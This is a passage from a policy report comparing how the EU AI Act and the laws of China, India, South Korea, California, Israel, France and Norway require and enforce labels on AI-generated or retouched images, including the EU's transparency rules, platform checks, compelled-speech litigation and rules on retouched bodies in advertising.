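| The change misleads | Original photograph or site visit | Site visit |

An inspection could find the evidence the case needs, since the employee's computer might still hold the model, the original image and half-finished versions. But an office might not send inspectors to Kraków over one image of a garden, and the agency could delete everything before they arrived.

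The office might prefer to pursue whoever supplied the tool. If a company offers the program under its own name, the company has to mark the output, even if the program is free and open source. If the agency downloaded a bare model and set it up itself, the model's developer has no duty under Article 50. The agency might then arguably count as the provider of its own system and have to mark the output as well as label it. The office would need to know which tool the employee used to decide which of these rules applies, and it couldn't establish that.

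A more determined deceiver can also keep the office from identifying who is responsible, which is otherwise the easy part of the case. A fraudster who advertises a house that doesn't exist will use a false name and may be outside the EU. The Act applies to foreign deployers who direct deep fakes at people in the Union, but the office would not know whom to fine.

### The authorities at work by December 2026

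Every member state must designate market surveillance authorities for the Act. They share enforcement with the AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which is responsible for the EU's own institutions. National authorities can act on a complaint or on their own initiative.

Poland's authority is only a few weeks old. 凤凰网, citing an announcement by the Polish digital ministry, reports that an AI office under the ministry began work on 28 October 2026. The office can inspect companies, order them to correct a violation by a deadline or stop using a system, and fine them. The report gives no staff numbers, though staffing will determine how many complaints like the one about the pylon receive more than an acknowledgement.

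The ministry called its office the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up. This is open to dispute because Spain created a dedicated AI supervision agency, AESIA, in 2023, and countries can also give the job to an existing regulator. The labelling duty had applied to Polish deployers for 87 days before the office opened. In August, iMagazine had warned in a headline that Polish companies faced a period of legal uncertainty.

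Neither 凤凰网 nor iMagazine mentions a fine or an investigation under Article 50 in its report on the 2 December deadline. Two news reports cannot rule out either, and authorities don't always announce an investigation when they open it. But an early fine for missing marks would have been surprising, because most generators in use were on the market before August and had until 2 December to comply. 凤凰网 also reports that common technical standards for marking and shared detection are still being prepared, so an authority would find it hard to say exactly how good a mark must be.

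The division of work may also cause trouble, because the national authorities are the newest and supervise the providers with the worst record of marking their output. The AI Office supervises the large companies that run their own general-purpose models, and many of those companies already mark their pictures. National authorities supervise apps built on another company's model. In the 2025 survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues, such apps were much less likely to mark their output than companies with their own models.

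### Large providers and determined deceivers

Sceptics expect enforcement to reach Google and OpenAI but miss the people who deceive, and the pylon case largely supports them. An agency that uses a well-known chatbot leaves a watermark, a signed file and a chat history, whereas one using a model that doesn't mark its images can deny having used AI. The labelling duty also doesn't cover many of the most harmful pictures, because private individuals post them. Even perfect enforcement of Article 50 wouldn't make platforms label the deep fakes they now miss.

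Enforcement could even backfire. An agent who learns that ChatGPT's pictures can be traced may pay a retoucher or switch to a tool that doesn't mark its images. If honest agencies label their pictures, buyers may trust unlabelled ones more, as viewers did in some of the experiments.

The argument for the rules depends on enforcing them against providers. An inspector can check providers easily from a desk by making test pictures and looking for the marks. If a tool fails to mark one picture in 20, the chance that 60 test pictures would all carry a mark is 0.95⁶⁰, or less than 5 percent, so an afternoon of testing would probably expose the fault. While a case against a deployer takes four separate proofs and concerns one garden, a successful case against a provider affects every picture the tool makes from then on, including those made by private users who have no duty to label them.

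Those marks are useful even if no authority ever fines a deployer. The buyer could have checked the picture of the garden before setting out, and a newspaper could check a reader's photograph the same way. Most people who alter a picture with AI, like the police in Westbrook, aren't trying to defeat an investigation.

The second view seems stronger, provided nobody expects the Act to stop fraud. The Act's success depends on how many tools mark their output and how easily people can read the marks, and the number of fines for deep fakes will be a poor measure of either. For photographs, the most useful early inspections would be of the object-removal tools in phones and editing programs, including those whose makers haven't signed the code. Inspectors could remove a pylon, a bystander and a crack in a wall from a set of test photographs, then check which results carry a mark. The exemption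 for minor edits gives providers more room to omit marks in these tools than in any others, and no court has yet ruled on how far it extends.

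## Labelling rules and their enforcement outside the EU AI Act

China's rules on labelling AI content took effect in September 2025, South Korea's in January 2026, India's in February and California's in August. They differ from the EU's Article 50 most clearly in how they treat platforms. The EU only encourages platforms to keep marks, but China and India require them to check what users upload, and from January 2027 California will require large platforms to look for marks. Israel, France and Norway have older laws on retouched advertising, which apply whether or not the retoucher used AI.

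### Platform checks and mass removals in China

Four Chinese authorities, including the internet regulator and the police ministry, issued the labelling Measures on 7 March 2025, effective 1 September. AI services must add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Mok (2025), in *Measures for Labeling Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, singles out platforms' duty to verify labels. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025), app stores must check developers' labelling materials, and users must declare any AI content they post. Unlike the EU, China does not exempt private individuals.

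Article 6 of the Measures tells platforms what to do with an upload:

1. If the metadata contains an AI mark, the platform labels the post as AI-generated.
2. If there is no mark but the user declares AI, the platform says that the content may be AI-generated.
3. If there is neither, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, it says that it suspects AI.

The third step covers pictures from tools that add no marks, which largely escape the European rules. But it relies partly on forensic detection, so platforms will wrongly flag some ordinary photographs as suspect.

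The Measures cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes that AI has generated or synthesised. They contain no list of exempt edits like the European Commission's. The English translation by Sidley (2025) links them to China's earlier rules on "deep synthesis", which require visible labels from services that generate content or significantly change it, for example by replacing faces. Removing noise with AI probably doesn't change an image enough to require a label, but providers have little guidance on intermediate cases, such as upscaling a face.

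Companies appeared to comply quickly. Caixin Global (2025) reported that DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Douyin, Xiaohongshu and others had introduced watermarks, notices or detection tools by the start date. The Measures also forbid tampering with labels but set no fine of their own, so each authority punishes violations under the other laws it already enforces.

China has published much larger enforcement figures than anyone else, but only one row in this table specifically concerns missing labels.

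| Action | Posts or other items | Accounts | Apps or AI products | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase of the 2025 campaign | 960,000 | 3,700 | 3,500 | Misuse of AI, before the Measures applied |
| February 2026 | 543,000 | 13,421 | Not given | Unlabelled AI content |
| Reported in May 2026 | Not given | 98,000 | Not given | Undisclosed sources, often including AI use |
| Campaign reported in September 2026 | 5.6 million | 49,000 | 2,400 | Harmful AI content |

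The 2025 figures come from The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026). *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) describes the February action as the first major one the regulator had disclosed since labels became mandatory. The action covered Kuaishou, Bilibili and WeChat as well as Weibo and Douyin.

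Even that action covered more than labelling. TechNode (2026) lists invented stories, impersonation of public figures and fabricated incidents among the violations. If all the removed items came from the penalised accounts, each account had posted about 40 of them on average. The campaign appears to have targeted habitual fabricators, and probably few of the account holders had just sharpened a holiday photograph.

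The later totals are even harder to interpret. Asia Business Daily's *China Expands Crackdown and Sanctions in All-Out War Against Illegal AI Content* reports that the 98,000 accounts had failed to disclose the sources of their news. Many had hidden their use of AI to attract more views, but the report gives no number. The September totals come from the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), an AI-written summary in the organisation's incident monitor. They include violent material and content that endangers children.

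None of the totals separates images from video and text, or shows how many unlabelled posts the platforms missed or how many posts they removed by mistake. The regulator can also use labelling rules alongside much broader controls on speech. The campaign it launched on 30 April 2026 targeted low-grade AI material with "distorted cultural narratives", according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). A high number of removals is therefore weak evidence that labels are working.

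### Good-faith editing in India

India amended its rules for online intermediaries on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect on 20 February. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) called this a narrow window for platforms.

The rules cover "synthetically generated information". Hogan Lovells explains that this means pictures, audio and video "artificially or algorithmically" created or altered with a computer so that they appear authentic. The definition includes only material that shows people or events in a way that makes them indistinguishable from real ones. It does not require the use of AI, so a convincing manual Photoshop edit arguably counts too. A picture of a garden with an electricity pylon edited out may fall outside the rules, because it shows neither a person nor an event.

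Routine editing done in good faith is exempt. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq lists two further exemptions, one for preparing documents and educational or research materials, and one for improving accessibility, clarity or discoverability. According to a second analysis on Mondaq, colour correction and similar edits lose their exemption if they materially distort the content.

That condition works better for the Auckland police photograph than a list of exempt tools would. Indian enforcers could exempt the sharpening as a whole and still object to the false logo. They would need the bass or the original file to object, and they might also have to examine the editor's intentions, which EU enforcers can ignore when deciding whether a picture is a deep fake.

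Services that let people make synthetic content must label it prominently and embed permanent metadata or another record of its origin, including a unique identifier. They must not let users remove the label or the record, according to the legal publisher Chambers. Platforms with more than five million users must also ask users to declare synthetic content, check the declarations by technical means and label the content, LexisNexis (2026) reports. Forensic detectors miss many AI images, so these checks will miss many false declarations unless the image carries a mark.

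The amendments set no specific fine for a missing label, but a platform that fails in its duties risks losing its protection from liability for what users post, which could cost it much more than a fine. Platforms previously had 24 to 36 hours to remove unlawful content, whether or not AI made it, and the amendments cut this to two or three hours. The short deadline and the risk of liability give platforms a strong reason to remove a disputed photograph before anybody has found the original.

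Nishith Desai Associates (2026), an Indian law firm, and the other commentators wrote around the time the rules took effect. They describe duties and legal risks rather than completed cases, so there is no evidence yet from India on how well its good-faith test works.

### South Korea's suspended fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree have applied since 22 January 2026, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users about it in advance and clearly label output that is hard to distinguish from reality. Digital Today notes that only AI businesses have to label, and that the decree allows more flexible notices inside a service than on content users take elsewhere. A newspaper that only uses somebody else's image tool therefore has no labelling duty under the Act.

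The realism test was designed for generated pictures and works poorly for enhanced photographs. A sharpened photograph and one in which the software has changed a number plate both look real, because most of each is real. An inspector can't tell them apart by asking whether viewers would mistake them for reality.

A company that fails to label can be fined up to 30 million won, or about $20,400, according to Ynet's *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*. That is a small sum for a large technology company, although Ynet calls the penalties hefty. The government is not yet imposing fines because it promised a grace period of at least a year. Yoo (2026) reports that the grace period also covers fact-finding investigations, and that a support desk helps businesses prepare.

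In June, *Korea Introduces AI Basic Act to Promote Innovation and Trustworthy AI Governance* (Chung, 2026) still gave the grace period as one year, which would end no earlier than 22 January 2027. The absence of fines by December 2026 therefore reflects government policy and is not evidence of good compliance. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the ministry as wanting an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The grace period gives small companies time to adapt, but because investigations are also suspended, the government will learn less about which tools fail to mark their output.

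### California's marks, platforms and cameras

California's AI Transparency Act applies first to companies that make generative AI systems with over a million monthly users. Since 2 August 2026, these providers have had to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create. They must also provide a free detection tool and let users add a visible label. Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) explains that the tool must help people check whether that provider's system created or altered a file.

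The Act was originally due to take effect on 1 January 2026. On 13 October 2025 the governor signed an amendment, AB 853, that postponed the start to August 2026 and extended the Act to others in stages.

| Who must act | Start date | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI providers | 2 August 2026 | Hidden marks, optional visible labels and a free detector |
| Platforms with more than two million monthly users | 1 January 2027 | Detect, show and keep standard records of origin |
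| Sites that host AI models for download | 1 January 2027 | Not knowingly offer systems that omit the required disclosures |
| Makers of cameras and other recording devices | 1 January 2028, for new devices | Offer a hidden disclosure in what the device records |

Audits have repeatedly found that platforms remove these records from uploads, and the platform rule addresses this failure. From January 2027, according to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), platforms must show whether standard records describe content as AI-generated or altered, name the system or device, and let users view or download the data. They do not have to judge unmarked pictures by eye or with a forensic detector. This avoids many false accusations, but pictures from tools that do not add marks will still appear without a warning.

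Unlike the EU's rules, the provider duties contain no general exemption for routine editing. For platforms, the amendment refers to content that AI has generated or "substantially altered", so it is again difficult to separate cleaning a photograph from changing it. The camera rule instead supplies a record for ordinary photographs, though this record cannot rule out detail generated by the phone's own software.

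Each violation carries a civil penalty of $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation. A provider that omitted the required mark for 30 days could owe at least $150,000. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can bring cases. By December 2026, the provider duties had been in force for only four months and the other duties had not begun, so it was too early to judge enforcement.

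### Compelled labels and free speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. The Supreme Court gives governments more room to require disclosures in advertising. In *Zauderer* (1985), it held that a state can require advertisers to include factual, uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. Political speech has much stronger protection, and requiring a large warning on satire may ruin the joke.

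This conflict reached court over two California election laws from 2024. One of them, AB 2839, prohibited people from distributing certain materially deceptive AI-altered content about elections. It allowed parody if it carried a label. In an image or video that contained text, the label had to be at least as large as the largest text. Christopher Kohls challenged the law after posting a parody campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice.

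Federal judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024. He found that the required label would have filled the screen in Kohls's video, and he considered the law too broad a response to a real danger. The requirement for a spoken disclosure in audio-only material survived the ruling. In August 2025 he decided that the law violated the First Amendment.

California argued that convincing fakes threaten elections and can spread faster than corrections, and that the law covered only harmful deception and allowed labelled parody. These are serious arguments, especially in the last days before a vote. But Mendez thought that people could answer false political speech with more speech, and that existing laws, such as those on defamation, already covered some of the harm.

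The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. Mendez struck it down in the same month, this time holding that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for material their users post. He did not decide whether requiring labels would have violated the platforms' free speech rights.

Minnesota defended its own ban on election deepfakes by stressing that the law covered only pictures and recordings realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to temporarily block the law. Kohls had no standing because he labelled his videos as parody, and the other challenger, a state legislator, had waited too long to seek urgent relief. The ruling did not settle whether the ban was constitutional.

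California's AI Transparency Act is probably easier to defend in court than the state's election laws. A hidden mark does not interrupt the picture, the visible label is optional for users, and the required information is mostly technical, such as the provider's name and the date. Platforms might still object to displaying this information. Their case would be stronger if a label gave viewers a false impression, as Instagram's "Made with AI" did on photographs with a speck of dust removed. A label that described the edit exactly would therefore be easier to defend, and would also be more useful to viewers.

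### Retouched bodies in Israel, France and Norway

Laws on retouched advertising require a notice when a person's appearance has been altered, whatever tool was used. Legislators wanted to reduce pressure on people, especially the young, to match idealised bodies. Experiments with viewers have produced mixed results on whether the notices help. Nobody can be punished for omitting a notice until someone establishes that the picture was retouched.

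In 2012, Israel became the first country to require a warning on advertising images altered to make models look thinner. The warning must cover 7 percent of the picture. The Norwegian government's *Endringer i markedsføringsloven mv. (merking av retusjert reklame)*, a 2021 bill that reviewed other countries' experience, found that people mostly ignored the Israeli law and that violations brought no sanctions. Instead, the fashion photographer who had campaigned for the law worked with Israel's largest consumer organisation on a public blacklist of offenders.

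France has required the words "Photographie retouchée" on retouched pictures of models since October 2017. Smaller changes, such as altering hair or removing blemishes, are exempt. According to the Norwegian bill, the French penalty is €37,500 or 30 percent of the cost of producing the advertisement. One picture agency stopped using retouched images, but in 2021 the Norwegian government considered it too early to judge the law's effect and did not report the number of French cases. The Swedish consumer organisation Sveriges Konsumenter (2026) described both the French and the Norwegian rules as current law in March 2026.

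Norway's law, in force since 1 July 2022, is much stricter about small edits. The Norwegian Consumer Authority's guideline requires a label if an advertiser removes a single pimple. The law applies to any change to the shape, size or skin of a body or face, including changes made with a filter while taking the picture. It covers influencers as well as companies, and publishers or advertising agencies can be liable for contributing to a violation. The standard label takes up about 7 percent of the picture and normally goes in the upper left corner.

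Some of the law's exemptions closely follow its purpose. An advertiser can change the colour of a model's hair, replace the building behind them or remove another person from the picture without a label, but removing a freckle would require one. Adjusting brightness is normally exempt too, but may not be if it changes how the body looks. Rules based on effect avoid the question of whether AI was involved, but legislators have to decide which effect matters.

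Labelling rules can also leave gaps as technology changes. The Norwegian Consumer Authority (Forbrukertilsynet, 2024) concluded in its report for 2023 that Norway's labelling rule does not cover people generated entirely by AI, because there is no real body for the picture to depart from. An advertiser who slims a real model must therefore add a label, but one who generates an impossibly slim model need not, although other marketing rules may apply.

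In Norway, unusually, if inspectors suspect retouching, the advertiser has to prove that the picture was not retouched. The authority recommends keeping all original files for this purpose. In the missing pylon case in Poland, such a rule would have let the office demand the garden photograph from the estate agency and act if the agency did not produce it, without first proving which software the agency had used.

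The trade publication Kom24 reported that authorities had carried out only two inspections in a little over three years and had penalised nobody. The authority maintained that the rule had a preventive effect. In its 2023 report, it said it would look further into tools that could help detect retouching, so a year and a half after the law took effect it still had no established way of finding suspicious pictures in large numbers.

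Compliance is difficult to measure for the same reason. Without the original files, outsiders cannot tell whether influencers who post no labels are breaking the law or have stopped retouching their advertisements. CORQ, a publication about influencer marketing, reported in February 2023 that very little seemed to have changed since the law took effect. The authority was investigating complaints but had issued no fines.

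Oslo offers better evidence that rules can change behaviour, at least when the city owns the advertising space. In 2018 its council decided that retouched pictures could appear in that space only with a clear label. The city wrote the requirement into its advertising contracts for bus shelters, city bikes and underground trains, and would not renew the contracts of companies that could not comply. According to the Norwegian bill, advertisers responded by no longer using retouched pictures, so labels were rare. However, the bill does not describe any check of original files, so the claim relies on what advertisers told the city or what its staff could see.

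The Norwegian authority has been much more active where an inspector can see the violation in the advertisement itself, as with one for lip injections, than where it depends on retouching, which is not noticeable when done competently. In 2023 it wrote to 34 cosmetic clinics about social media advertising that could increase pressure on children's body image, and all of them had complied by the end of the year. Forbrukertilsynet's *Årsrapport 2025* describes similar action in April 2025 against three clinics, which removed their posts or hid them from children after a warning.

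### What an enforcer has to prove

If somebody narrows a real model's waist in a swimwear advertisement on social media and adds no label, an enforcer's starting point differs greatly from one set of rules to another.

| Rules | What the enforcer has to establish | If somebody retouched the waist by hand |
|---|---|---|
| China | AI significantly changed the picture, and a service, user or platform failed in its duty | Not covered |
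| India | Somebody altered a realistic picture of a person, and the edit was not routine work in good faith | Arguably covered |
| South Korea | An AI business supplied realistic output without the required label | Not covered |
| California | A large provider's system left out the hidden disclosure | Not covered |
| Israel | Editing made the model look thinner, though no penalty follows | Covered |
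| France | Editing changed the model's figure | Covered |
| Norway | There are grounds to suspect that the advertiser changed the body; the advertiser must then prove otherwise | Covered |

California's provider rule is the easiest to test because, as with the EU's marking duty, an inspector needs only the tool. But the test shows only whether the tool meets the rule, and the advertiser could still publish the image with the narrowed waist without a visible label.

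Norway makes a suspected violation easier to prove than any of the other jurisdictions, but it had imposed no penalties after more than three years. Changing the burden of proof does not help when nobody suspects a picture. China reduces that problem by making platforms search for marks and traces, and its regulator can then order removals without proving each case in court. However, people can lose a post or an account because of a mistaken suspicion, and there is no published error rate.

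A combination of duties would be more practical for professional photography. Providers could mark edits, platforms could preserve those marks, and advertisers or estate agents could be required to produce the original when a complaint gave good reason to doubt a picture. The duty to produce the original would also cover retouching by hand. It should be limited to people who publish pictures professionally, since a private person can't reasonably be expected to keep every original. It would work less well for pictures from phones that smooth skin or reshape faces before saving the first file.
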